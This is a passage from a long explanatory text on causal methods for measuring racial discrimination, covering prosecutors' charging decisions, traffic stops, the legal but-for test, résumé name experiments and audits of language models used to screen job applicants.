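The figures depend on strong assumptions. The unadjusted gap in arrests was 8.3 points, so accounting for the district, the hour, the officer's assignment and the other pre-treatment variables barely changed it. Either those variables explain very little or the records lack the variables that matter. Rahmattalabi and Xiang also assume that officers treat everyone they perceive as Black alike, whatever their skin tone. To satisfy positivity, they dropped the 21 per cent of the data that fell into combinations of categories with drivers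 of only one race.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang trained a classifier on the estimated outcomes under the perception "White", starting from the search. It predicted arrests with 92.1 per cent accuracy, slightly less than the 92.4 to 93.3 per cent of three standard methods for reducing unfairness. The gap between the races in predicted arrests was 1.1 points, compared with 7.6 to 9.6 points for the standard methods. The researchers also report a causal disparity of exactly zero, but their method guarantees that result, so it is not separate evidence of fairness.

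The arrest-stage estimate is also hard to interpret because the officer who searches a driver is often the one who arrests him. For the treatment to begin at the arrest, this officer would have to perceive the driver as Black during the search and as White a few minutes later. That could happen, for example if the name on the driving licence changed the officer's mind, but it must be rare.

### Prosecutors and the people police arrest

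The timing is much clearer when someone else makes the second decision. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) studies prosecutors, who read a police report about an arrested person and decide whether to bring charges. The records omit people whom the police considered arresting but let go. Other researchers had warned that if officers arrest people partly because of race, comparisons among those arrested will have post-treatment bias.

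Gaebler and colleagues answer that the officer's perception of race and the prosecutor's are two separate treatments. An arrest comes after the first but before the second, so in a study of prosecutors it is a pre-treatment variable. So is the police report, even if the officer slanted it against a Black suspect.

Let M be 1 for people whom the police arrest, and let Y(b) and Y(w) be the charging decisions if the prosecutor perceives the person as Black or as White. The estimand is

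E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1],

the average effect of the prosecutor's perception among people under arrest. To estimate it from records, an analyst needs a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

Here Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, z is either of its two values, and X is what else the analyst knows about the case. This condition is exchangeability, restricted to people under arrest. It fails if, for example, prosecutors read witness statements that the analyst never sees, and such statements are more common in cases with White suspects. The analyst also needs positivity, which Gaebler and colleagues call overlap.

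If both conditions hold, the analyst can sort the cases into types, find the racial gap in charging within each type, and average the gaps, weighted by how common each type is. If Black suspects are 4 points more likely to face charges in burglary cases and 1 point more likely in drug cases, and each type makes up half of all arrests, the estimate is 2.5 points.

The effect of the prosecutor's perception of race excludes any effect of perceived race on the arrest. Suppose officers would arrest 40 of 100 people if they perceived them all as Black and 20 if they perceived them all as White, and the prosecutor charges half of those arrested whatever their race. The effect of the prosecutor's perception is zero. But the total effect of perceived race across both decisions is 10 percentage points, because 20 of the 100 would be charged if perceived as Black and 10 if perceived as White. The total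 effect is written E[Y(b, M(b)) − Y(w, M(w))], where M is arrest, Y is being charged, and b and w stand for being perceived as Black or White. Records of arrested people alone are generally not enough to estimate it.

Gaebler and colleagues checked the argument with simulated data in which officers discriminated both in their arrests and in their reports. When the analyst had all the information the prosecutor had, the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true effect 94 to 96 per cent of the time, however biased the arrests were. When the analyst lacked the police report, the intervals contained the true effect only 1 to 30 per cent of the time, and the estimates were too low.

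They then examined felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019, comparing 25,918 cases by race and 34,871 by gender. Prosecutors charged 51 per cent of Black suspects and 50 per cent of White suspects. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offences and other case details, Black suspects were 0.8 percentage points less likely than White suspects to face charges, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely. Men were 2.5 points more likely to face charges than similar women, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.7.

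Some of what prosecutors knew, such as forensic evidence, was missing from the data. Gaebler and colleagues calculated that a missing factor as informative as criminal history could not reverse the sign of either estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offences could reverse the estimate for race. In the extreme case of a missing factor as informative as everything except the alleged offences, the effect of race could exceed 13 points. They conclude that perceived race and gender had limited effects on charging in this county, which seems reasonable, though the data can't rule out a moderate effect. Recorded race also only approximates the race prosecutors perceived. The county listed Hispanic people as White, so the researchers used surnames to separate the two groups.

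The result may not apply elsewhere. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2014 study of nearly 40,000 people in the federal system, which found that charging decisions were a main source of the sentencing gap between Black and White defendants. They also cite an experiment that varied the suspect's race in cases given to prosecutors and found no bias.

### When officers cannot see a driver's race

The New Orleans study begins with people the police have already stopped. It is harder to study whether race affects who gets stopped, because nobody records the drivers officers let pass. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway's veil-of-darkness test, published in 2006, avoids this problem by comparing stops made at the same time of day in daylight and in darkness. At half past six in the evening, for example, it is light in summer and dark in winter. If much the same people drive at that time all year, and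 officers find it harder to make out a driver's race in the dark, then Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight if officers are targeting them. If they make up 30 per cent of stops at that time in daylight and 25 per cent after dark, some officers are probably acting on race when they can see it.

Darkness weakens the link between a driver's appearance and the officer's perception and, ideally, leaves the rest of the causal graph unchanged. The veil-of-darkness test can miss discrimination where street lighting is good, since officers can still see drivers at night. It can also mislead if different people are on the road in winter, or if one group's driving changes more than another's after dark.

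Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, found variation in perception in a different place. State patrol officers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas record the race they perceive, and they sometimes record the same driver as Hispanic at one stop and White at another. Gera and Pierson identified 54,170 such drivers, with 157,755 stops between them, and fitted the model

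y_it = α_i + βX_it + δr_it + ε_it.

Here y_it is 1 if officers searched driver i at stop t, and r_it is 1 if they perceived the driver as Hispanic. α_i captures everything about a driver that stays the same between stops, X_it covers recorded circumstances that change, such as place and time, and ε_it is the error. The coefficient δ is then how much the perception changes the probability that the same driver is searched. The estimate was 0.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.5, which is small in absolute terms but about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7 per cent.

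This comparison needs far fewer controls than a comparison between different people. The only variables that could bias it are those that vary between stops of the same driver, affect both the perception and the search, and have an innocent explanation. For instance, an officer might search more often and also be quicker to see drivers as Hispanic. Controlling for the individual officer, the county and the time of the stop hardly changed the result.

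It is less certain that officers perceive a driver's race before deciding whether to search, as Gera and Pierson assume. If an officer sometimes searches first and then records the driver as Hispanic because of the search, the perception is partly an effect of the decision. They think this is unlikely because people judge race very quickly, and add that it would itself be a troubling form of bias. The drivers they study are also an unusual group, about 1 per cent of all drivers in the data, and officers may treat drivers they consistently perceive as Hispanic differently.

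### The but-for test

American civil-rights laws typically forbid treating people worse "because of" or "on account of" race or sex, and Greiner reads this wording as a call for a causal inquiry. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court applied the but-for test, under which a person's sex is a cause of an outcome if changing it would have changed the outcome. An outcome can have several but-for causes. An employer who fires a woman for being late, but would have kept a man who was just as late, has fired her because of her sex as well as her lateness.

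In potential-outcomes notation, sex is a but-for cause of a decision about an employee if Y(1) and Y(0) differ for her. The perception approach gives "had her sex been different" a fairly definite meaning, namely "had the employer believed she was a man and known the same things about her record." It also classifies employers' mistakes sensibly. An employer who rejects a Sikh applicant because he thinks the applicant is Muslim has acted on perceived religion, and a study of applicants' actual religions would put the case in the wrong group.

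Making perceived sex the treatment does not settle the disagreement between the majority and the dissent in *Bostock*. We can suppose that the employer believed a gay male employee was a woman, but we still have to decide whether the employer believed this woman was attracted to men or to women.

The but-for test can also miss discrimination. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because she is Black, but would have rejected her anyway for not having a driving licence. Both potential outcomes are rejection, so her perceived race made no difference. *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* treats mixed-motive cases as having more than one sufficient cause, and criticizes the but-for standard as too restrictive. Since 1991, federal employment law has also let a plaintiff win, with more limited remedies, by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor.

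Courts often ask for a real person to stand in for the missing potential outcome. Kohler-Hausmann describes a 1999 challenge to Project Exile, a programme in Virginia that moved gun cases from state courts to federal courts, where sentences were much heavier. About 90 per cent of the defendants were Black. The court wanted evidence of White defendants in a similar position whose cases had stayed in the state courts, and the defendant had none. The government said it had chosen cities with the most violent crime, which, because of segregation, were often places where many Black people lived. Someone who begins the analysis when a prosecutor opens a file takes the choice of cities as given, although race could have influenced that choice.

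### Discrimination before the chosen moment

Greiner writes in *Timing Is Everything* that the method works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened before the first perception. The law usually excuses an employer for the poor schools an applicant attended. It may be less likely to excuse a university that spends less on women's sport because its female students show less interest. Earlier stereotyping probably shaped that interest, and we might want the university to counteract it. If so, an analyst can't take the students' preferences as given, which leaves fewer variables to adjust for and makes exchangeability less plausible.

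The prosecutors' data contain a similar case, in which a policy could be unfair even if the prosecutor's perception of race had no effect on charging. Among 1,637 people arrested for drug possession, prosecutors charged Black and White suspects at nearly the same rate, so there was little sign that they treated the two groups differently. But 62 per cent of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents. Gaebler and colleagues say that this could amount to disparate impact if prosecuting drug possession does not serve the community's goals.

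Weinberger's main objection is that perception can't simply take the place of race in a causal graph. In the hiring example, replacing A with P everywhere would turn the first equation into

Q = 60 − 10P + U.

The graph needs separate variables for whatever affected the applicant's schooling and for what the employer perceives. Otherwise, it would mean that what the employer believes today lowered her qualifications years ago. Greiner and Rubin's approach therefore gives a clear meaning to only one arrow in the graph.

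Defenders reply that an analyst who cares about earlier discrimination can choose an earlier starting point. Gaebler and colleagues show that the total effect of race on people the police have stopped is also a second-stage effect, if the analyst imagines the process beginning when an officer first spots someone. They think no starting point is privileged, not even birth, because the parents' race came earlier. Rahmattalabi and Xiang likewise say that the method remains valid if the analyst goes back to college admission, but that estimation becomes harder. A later starting point makes more variables pre-treatment and exchangeability more believable, but it also misses more of the earlier discrimination.

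This is a good answer for much of the 10 points lost through schooling. Weinberger accepts that other people's perceptions could account for that path too, and an analyst could in principle study the teacher who underrated the applicant or the admissions officer who turned her down. But some of the loss may not have come from anyone's perception of her. If a bank refused her grandparents a mortgage because they were Black, her parents may have had less money and sent her to a worse school, where every teacher treated her fairly. The bank acted on its perception of her grandparents' race, so changing how everyone perceived her from birth would not have changed its decision.

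## What do experiments that vary names and other signals measure?

Researchers who write the job applications can choose what an employer perceives. In a correspondence experiment, also called an audit study, they send employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names and count the replies. Random assignment justifies assuming exchangeability, which is hard to defend when an analyst works from ordinary records. It is less clear exactly which of the employer's perceptions change with the name.

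### Two experiments on employers

The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004). In 2001 and 2002, the two economists sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They usually sent four to each employer, two with stronger credentials and two with weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly chose one résumé to get a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and gave the other a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

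Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names. A White-sounding name therefore raised callbacks by about 50 per cent, roughly as much as eight more years of work experience would. Stronger credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5 to nearly 11 per cent for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for those with Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

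It is harder to tell from these data how many employers discriminated. About 8.4 per cent favoured the White-sounding names and 3.5 per cent favoured the Black-sounding ones, while 83 per cent called nobody. But the four résumés also differed in other ways, and an employer who calls only one applicant can't avoid favouring one kind of name.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), avoided this problem by applying to the same companies many times. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American employers, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. A Black-sounding name made employers 2.1 percentage points, or about 9 per cent, less likely to contact the applicant.

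This is much lower than the earlier 50 per cent, mostly because these companies contacted more applicants overall, about 24 per cent compared with about 8 per cent in the earlier experiment. In percentage points, the gaps of 2.1 and 3.2 are fairly close. Kline and colleagues add that very large firms may discriminate less than others, so the two results don't show how much discrimination has changed over time.

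The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black-sounding names, of which only about one should be a false positive. For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Kusner and colleagues had warned that an average could hide this kind of discrimination in both directions.

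### The effects of a name, a perception and a race

Bertrand and Mullainathan note that their results are technically about "the racial soundingness of names", although they call them racial differences for convenience. Three effects are easy to confuse. The effect of the name is the difference it makes to write Greg instead of Jamal on the same résumé. The effect of perceived race is the difference it makes if the employer believes the applicant is White instead of Black. The effect of race is the difference it would make if the applicant had been White, including any difference in schooling and work history.

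The number for each is different in the invented hiring example, where members of the group lose 10 points through qualifications and the employer deducts 5. Suppose every member of the group has a distinctive name, and the employer recognises 80 per cent of these names and never mistakes anyone else for a member.

| Effect | What changes | Average difference in hiring score |
|---|---|---|
| of the name | the name on the résumé | 4 |
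| of perceived race | the employer's belief | 5 |
| of race | qualifications and the name | 14 |

A name experiment measures the 4 points. To get from there to the effect of perceived race, a researcher also needs to know how often the name changes the employer's belief. Let N be the name, P the perceived race and Y the employer's response. Then

(E[Y | N = Greg] − E[Y | N = Jamal]) / (Pr[P = Black | N = Jamal] − Pr[P = Black | N = Greg]) = 4 / 0.8 = 5.

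The reasoning is the same as in Holland's encouragement design, with the name in place of the invitation to join a congregation. If no employer takes each name to signal the opposite of what was intended, the result is the average effect of the belief among employers whose belief the name changes.

The calculation also depends on the exclusion condition, that the name affects the employer's response only through perceived race. If Y(n, p) is the response to an applicant with name n whom the employer perceives as belonging to race p, the condition is

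Y(n, p) = Y(n′, p)

for any two names n and n′. An employer who believes that both Jamal and Lamar are Black should respond to them in the same way.

The 14 points can't be calculated from the 5 in this way, because the researchers made the résumés equally good. Gaddis (2017) points out that most Black parents do not give their children distinctive first names, and Bertrand and Mullainathan accept that their results may not apply to the average Black applicant. Both experiments stop when the employer makes contact, so they can't detect discrimination at an interview.

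### When a name also suggests social class

A name can violate the exclusion condition if it conveys something besides race. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 combinations of first and last names (*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, 2022). On average, respondents thought people with White or Asian names had more education and higher incomes than people with Black names, and rated people with Hispanic names lowest. Three of the study's five surveys asked about race first, which might have brought stereotypes to mind, but a survey that asked only about class found a similar pattern.

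Suppose an employer deducts 3 points from applicants he believes are Black and 4 points from applicants he believes grew up poor. He takes every Jamal to be Black and every Greg to be White, and he thinks that 70 per cent of Jamals and 20 per cent of Gregs grew up poor. Being named Jamal rather than Greg then lowers an applicant's score by an average of 3 + 4 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 5 points. An employer with the same beliefs who deducts nothing for race and 10 points for poverty would produce the same 5-point effect, so researchers could not use the result to distinguish the two employers.

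Whether this breaks the exclusion condition depends on why the employer thinks Jamal is poor. If he thinks that Jamal is probably Black and therefore probably poor, his belief about poverty is a consequence of perceived race, and the condition holds. The 5 points are then the total effect of perceived race, including the effect of the employer's stereotype. But if the name Jamal suggests a poorer family than another equally Black-sounding name would, some of its effect doesn't go through perceived race, and the condition fails.

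There is good evidence that some names do this. In *Signaling Class* (2023), Gaddis compared birth records with 7,695 people's impressions of 636 names. The class of the parents who give a name to their children had a large effect on the perceived class of Black-sounding names, but only a small effect for White-sounding ones. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, discussed below, also found that the traits people associate with first names vary widely among names that signal the same race and gender.

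It is less clear that employers act on these impressions. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find how many mothers of children with each name had finished high school. If class explained the gap in callbacks, names given by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Within each of the four groups by race and sex, they received slightly fewer, although none of these correlations was statistically significant. The test is weak because each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés. Crabtree and colleagues also object that people often misjudge economic conditions, so mothers' actual education may be a poor guide to what employers believe.

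Kline and colleagues, who had far more data, tested whether employers treated first names differently within each race and sex group. They could not reject the hypothesis that all the names in a group had the same effect. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, tested the exclusion condition in another audit with many aliases. Crabtree and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people in such experiments don't respond to class signals.

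These results make it unlikely that a few names with unusual class associations produced the gap. They are weaker evidence about a class signal that nearly all Black-sounding names share. In one of the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, respondents perceived most Black names as lower class than most White names, so comparing Black names with each other covers only part of the relevant range of perceived class. Employers probably respond to perceived race, but we can't say how much of that response comes from their beliefs about class.

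### Choosing names and adding signals

The simplest remedy is to find out what people infer from names before using them. Bertrand and Mullainathan took names from Massachusetts birth records, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not recognise them as Black names, even though they are much more common among Black men.

Researchers can now use published ratings to pick Black-sounding and White-sounding names that people associate with the same social class. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides another data set for the same purpose.

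Using many names also helps, because no single name then has much influence on the result. Bertrand and Mullainathan used nine first names for each combination of race and sex. Kline and colleagues added ten more to each group and combined them with distinctive last names to make about 500 full names per group, which also let them test for differences between names.

However, matching names on class can leave out some of the discrimination an experiment is supposed to measure. Crabtree and colleagues say the class signal can be seen as "a feature, not a bug" or the reverse. If employers assume that Black applicants are poor because they are Black, that assumption is one way racial discrimination works. An experiment that used only Black names with middle-class associations would then be adjusting for a post-treatment variable, like the analyst who compared only the men and women who had passed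 a biased interview.

Another remedy is to vary class separately. In a factorial experiment, researchers assign several signals independently, so that every combination occurs. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta's *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) reanalyses a pilot study in which Libgober emailed 96 Californian lawyers on behalf of fictitious people who said they had been wrongly accused of drink-driving. Each email signalled the sender's race through a name, and also signalled gender and income. Each signal had two levels, which made eight kinds of email, and twelve lawyers received each kind. These are the reply rates with male and female senders combined.

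| Signalled income | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 10 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 25 points |
| high | 8 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 12.5 points |

The average of the two gaps, 18.75 percentage points, is the main effect of the race signal. The main effect of income, calculated the same way, is −2.1 points, so lawyers replied slightly less often to people who seemed to have high incomes. If the lawyers had been responding only to the wealth a name suggested, an explicit signal of income should have mattered too.

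With 96 lawyers, though, the estimates are very imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for race runs from 0.8 to 36.7 points, and the result is no longer significant after a strict correction for testing seven effects at once. The interval for income runs from −20 to +16 points, so income could have a large effect in either direction. The gap between the races was half as large at high incomes, but that difference could also be due to chance. Pashley and colleagues calculate that a study would need 768 lawyers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting effects as large as the pilot's estimates for race, gender and the interaction between gender and income.

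A factorial experiment also controls only what the email states, and the reader may believe more than that about the sender's class. In their fifth survey, Crabtree and colleagues told respondents whether a person had a high-school diploma, a state university degree or an Ivy League degree. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same education. The difference was much smaller, but still present, for Ivy League graduates.

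Other signals of race may be worse than names. Crabtree and colleagues suspect that photographs and recordings convey even more besides race than names do. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered listing membership of a minority organisation on the résumés, but decided that this would convey more than race. Kline and colleagues used club membership to signal sexual orientation, and gave other applicants political or academic clubs to separate the effect of the signal from that of belonging to any club.

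### Why an artificial name is still informative

Even with a perfect set of names, it is puzzling that we take the results of résumé experiments as evidence about how employers treat real Black applicants. When a researcher assigns a name at random, the name no longer depends on the applicant's race, so it carries no information about it. The applicants in these experiments are also fictitious, so they have no race.

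Weinberger calls this kind of experiment a signal manipulation. Normally, a category such as race influences a signal such as a name, which influences an outcome such as a callback. The researcher changes the signal from a value typical of one category to a value typical of another, without changing the category itself. The name then varies as it would have if the applicant's race had been different. Employers don't know that the name was chosen independently of race, so they read it in the usual way. If they learned that a computer was choosing the names, they would have no reason to infer anything from them, and the experiment would stop working.

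Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Buyers respond to the listing because listings are usually reliable, but they care about whether the painting is authentic. It would therefore be odd to conclude that authenticity is just a matter of how a painting is listed. Weinberger thinks the same is true of race and its signals.

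For a name to signal race, it must correlate with race outside the experiment, and the employer must treat it as a sign of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan's two checks correspond to these conditions. The name Maurice met the first, because birth records show that it is mainly a Black name, but failed the second.

Résumé experiments also have a moral element, because they hold applicants' qualifications fixed even though these too can correlate with race if discrimination has affected them. Weinberger says that this assumes an employer may consider qualifications without discriminating. The experiment cannot determine the separate question of whether other traits ought to vary along with race.

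The signal matters only because it indicates the category, so researchers should in principle be able to measure the same effect with different signals. Weinberger also counts the veil-of-darkness test as a signal manipulation, although it only hides the signal and doesn't make any driver look like a member of another race.

Weinberger suggests that racial discrimination might require the victim actually to belong to the race in question, which is harder to accept than the rest of the account. On this view, an employer who rejected a White applicant after mistaking him for Black would not have committed racial discrimination. Weinberger admits that this may be controversial, but argues that researchers and lawmakers are not mainly interested in such mistakes. That may be right about the purpose of the research, but the applicant still lost the job because of what the employer believes about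 Black people. The rest of the account doesn't depend on denying that this is racial discrimination.

Signal manipulation works best when the researcher controls everything the decision-maker learns. Changing the name would achieve little if the employer could still infer the applicant's race from a college or neighbourhood. In person, there can be too many signals to control. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many people in the audience reacted more negatively to the man playing Clinton than they had to Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much.

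That could mean gender bias had not hurt Clinton. But people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so a fairer test might have made the male Clinton smile less. Someone would then have to decide which other gestures, jokes and clothes to change. Weinberger accepts that when the list of changes has no clear end, the causal question no longer has a clear meaning. A résumé avoids most of this difficulty because it contains so little information.

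Weinberger also concedes that manipulating signals gives researchers no new way to separate race from class. They have to make that distinction before they choose the names. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* goes further, arguing that replacing race with its signals or with perceptions of it does not solve the problem of modularity.

### Language models that screen applicants

Kline and colleagues found that racial gaps varied little between the software providers that ran companies' hiring websites, so screening algorithms probably did not explain why some companies discriminated more than others. Employers now also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists candidate screening, job matching and conversations with applicants among their uses.

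A language model is in one respect a better subject for a name experiment than an employer, because a researcher can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name. In a new session the model has no record of the first version, whereas an employer would notice the repetition. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, the researcher sees both potential outcomes for every résumé, which is impossible in a study of employers. Many systems include some randomness, so the researcher should also submit identical copies to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

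*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) uses a paired design with 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés for each of fourteen models. It defines the gap as the percentage of White applicants for whom the model answers yes, minus the percentage of Black applicants. Only pairs with different answers affect this figure. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White applicant gets a yes, and c the number in which only the Black applicant does, the gap is

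100 × (b − c) / 24,024.

If b were 600 and c were 360 (invented values), the gap would be 1 percentage point, but the answer would have differed within 960 pairs, or 4 per cent of them. Looking only at the average gap would miss most of these cases.

Audits of language models have not found a single consistent pattern. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several of them.

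| Task | Size of the audit | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| giving advice | 42 prompt templates | worse for names associated with racial minorities and women, and worst for Black women |
| writing hiring emails | not stated | better for White than Hispanic applicants, but sensitive to the prompt |
| recommending applicants and salaries | 750,000 prompts | better for White female-sounding names |
| hiring, lending and medical triage | 36 planned comparisons | no difference that survived statistical correction |

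Women's names led to poor outcomes in the advice audit, but White women's names led to the best outcomes in the audit of hiring and salaries. Both results may be correct because the tasks and prompts differed, but neither supports a general claim about how language models treat women.

The last row describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, which made 36 comparisons between applications that differed only by name. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about two of these would look significant by chance even if names made no difference, so a correction is necessary. The absence of a significant difference doesn't prove that names had no effect, but it is a reason to be cautious about audits that report only their most striking comparisons.

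Vohra and Ravikiran also found that whether the prompt asked for a rating or a ranking could matter about as much as the demographic differences. This is plausible because a model that rates two applicants 8 out of 10 shows no gap, but a ranking has to put one of them first. A very slight tendency to favour one name could decide every close case. An auditor who wants to know how an employer's system treats applicants should therefore use the employer's own prompt and answer format.

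### Perception without a perceiver

For Greiner and Rubin, the treatment begins when a decision-maker first perceives someone's race. A language model calculates its response from a numerical representation of the résumé, and no step in this calculation has to correspond to a belief about the applicant. The effect of the name is still well defined, because the researcher can change the name and compare the responses, but the effect of perceived race is not well defined until someone specifies what counts as perception in a model.

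One option is to ask the model to guess the applicant's race, as Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in Chicago. But a model might guess correctly when asked and still not use that information when it scores résumés. Another option is to find a pattern of activity inside the model that distinguishes Black-sounding from White-sounding names, alter it while leaving the résumé's text unchanged, and see whether the score changes. That would be close to intervening on P directly, which nobody can do to an employer. The researcher would still have to show that the pattern represents race rather than social class or just a group of similar names.

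Weinberger's account is easier to apply, because it requires only a signal that tracks race and a system that responds to it as a sign of race. His point about interchangeable signals suggests how to test the second condition. A researcher could vary the name in one test, a student society in another and the applicant's dialect in a third. If all three shift the score in the same direction, the model is probably responding to something they have in common, such as race. If only the name shifts the score, the model may be responding more to the particular names than to race.

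Dialect is a concern. The pain-management paper cites research in which language models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. It also cites a study of nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), which found that the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' demographic identity after de-identification.

Deleting names therefore need not remove the signal. If R is the rest of the résumé, including its wording, schools, clubs and address, there are two routes from race to the model's response:

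A → N → Y

A → R → Y

Removing the name, N, closes only the first path. A model could still give lower scores to people who write in a certain dialect or belonged to a Black student society.

A standard name experiment cannot detect this. Once an employer deletes the names, the two versions of each test résumé are identical, and any difference in the model's answers is random. The measured gap will be about zero even if the model treats real Black applicants differently because their résumés differ from White applicants' in other ways. To test such a system, a researcher has to vary the rest of the résumé, which also contains the applicant's qualifications.

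## Should a comparison between groups hold everything else equal?

The economist James Heckman defined discrimination in 1998 as the effect of "varying race but keeping all else constant". Most résumé experiments follow this rule by changing only the name, because if the rest of the résumé changed too, the two applicants would differ in more than race. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* that nobody can apply the rule without first deciding what belongs to race and what belongs to "all else".

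### What a prosecutor reads into a file

Suppose a prosecutor reads two arrest files that list the same charge and no prior arrests. One arrestee is Black and the other is White. The usual estimand is

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)],

where b and w are the race the prosecutor perceives, x is everything else in the file, and Y is the decision to charge. The notation treats race and record as separate inputs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that a prosecutor takes them in separately. If perceiving someone as Black includes believing that he runs a higher lifetime risk of arrest, then a clean record is surprising in the Black arrestee and ordinary in the White one.

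The same thing happens with places. Suppose the police arrested both people in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor expects to see a Black arrestee from there but not a White one, so giving the two files the same location makes the arrestees differ in how unusual they seem to the prosecutor.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did it, and more likely to classify someone in low-status clothes as Black. Beliefs about race and beliefs about the rest of a situation therefore affect each other. But the finding about the push comes from comparing reactions to the same push when people of different races did it, so an all-else-equal comparison can still be informative.

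This is why they ask researchers for a theory of race to determine which beliefs are part of perceiving it, and a theory of fairness to determine which of those beliefs a prosecutor may act on. Many researchers adjust for income and criminal record to isolate the effect of perceived race, but experiments with names suggest that a Black-sounding name makes people think of both. If those beliefs are part of perceiving race, the adjustment removes part of the effect. A researcher may still have a good reason to adjust, but that reason has to come from a view about who deserves equal treatment, not from statistics.

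Who counts as the victim of discrimination can depend on the theory of fairness. Suppose that, among arrestees with the same number of prior arrests, prosecutors charge White people more often than Black people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite evidence of this pattern in misdemeanour cases. By Heckman's definition, the prosecutors discriminate against White people. But a prosecutor might reason that the police arrest Black people more readily, so a Black suspect's prior arrests are weaker evidence of what he has done. If it is fair for prosecutors to take that into account, the higher charging rate for White arrestees need not be discriminatory.

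Gaebler and colleagues separated discrimination by prosecutors from earlier discrimination by the police. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise the same objection here, arguing that earlier policing helped create the beliefs that prosecutors now hold about Black suspects. That is plausible, and it means that the effect of a perception depends on the history behind it, but researchers can still study the prosecutor's own decision.

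### A family of effects

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, accepts that race may consist partly of traits such as neighbourhood, but denies that a causal comparison has to hold those traits equal. The unit is one prosecutor reading one file. Let z be the race in the file, 1 for Black and 0 for White, and let v be the other traits, such as the place of arrest and the prior record. The prosecutor's response is y(z, v), and any contrast of the form

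y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

is an effect of race on that unit. If v and v′ are the same, this is the usual comparison. If they differ, it might compare a Black arrestee from Brownsville with a White arrestee from the Upper East Side, a rich and largely White part of Manhattan. The same prosecutor could have received either file, so both potential outcomes are well defined.

Leavitt argues that who counts as Black or White depends on actual or presumed descent. A White man whom the police arrest in Brownsville is unusual there, but he is still White. Leavitt is replying to the objection that such traits are part of what race is, which might seem to rule out half of these files.

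To get an average effect, a researcher must also decide how much weight to give each combination of traits. Write ȳ(z, v) for the average response of all the units to a given file. Leavitt's two extremes are

all-else-equal effect = Σ [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)] ρ(v)

within-race effect = Σ ȳ(1, v) q₁(v) − Σ ȳ(0, v) q₀(v),

where each sum runs over the possible values of v. The all-else-equal effect uses one set of weights, ρ, for both races. The within-race effect weights the Black files by q₁, which could be how common each combination of traits is among Black arrestees, and the White files by q₀, the equivalent for White arrestees.

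Suppose prosecutors charge 60 per cent of the people arrested in district X and 40 per cent of those arrested in district Y, whatever their race. The police make 80 per cent of their arrests of Black people in X, but only 20 per cent of their arrests of White people. Within each district the races have the same charging rate, so the all-else-equal effect is 0 for any choice of ρ. The within-race effect is

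(0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) − (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12.

Mixed effects fall between the extremes. They hold some traits equal and let others differ between the groups as they actually do. The example can be extended with a second trait, previous conviction. In each district, a previous conviction raises the charging rate by 0.2, and 50 per cent of Black arrestees and 30 per cent of White arrestees have one.

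| Held equal | Allowed to differ by race | Effect of race on charging |
|---|---|---|
| district and convictions | nothing | 0 |
| district | convictions | 0.04 |
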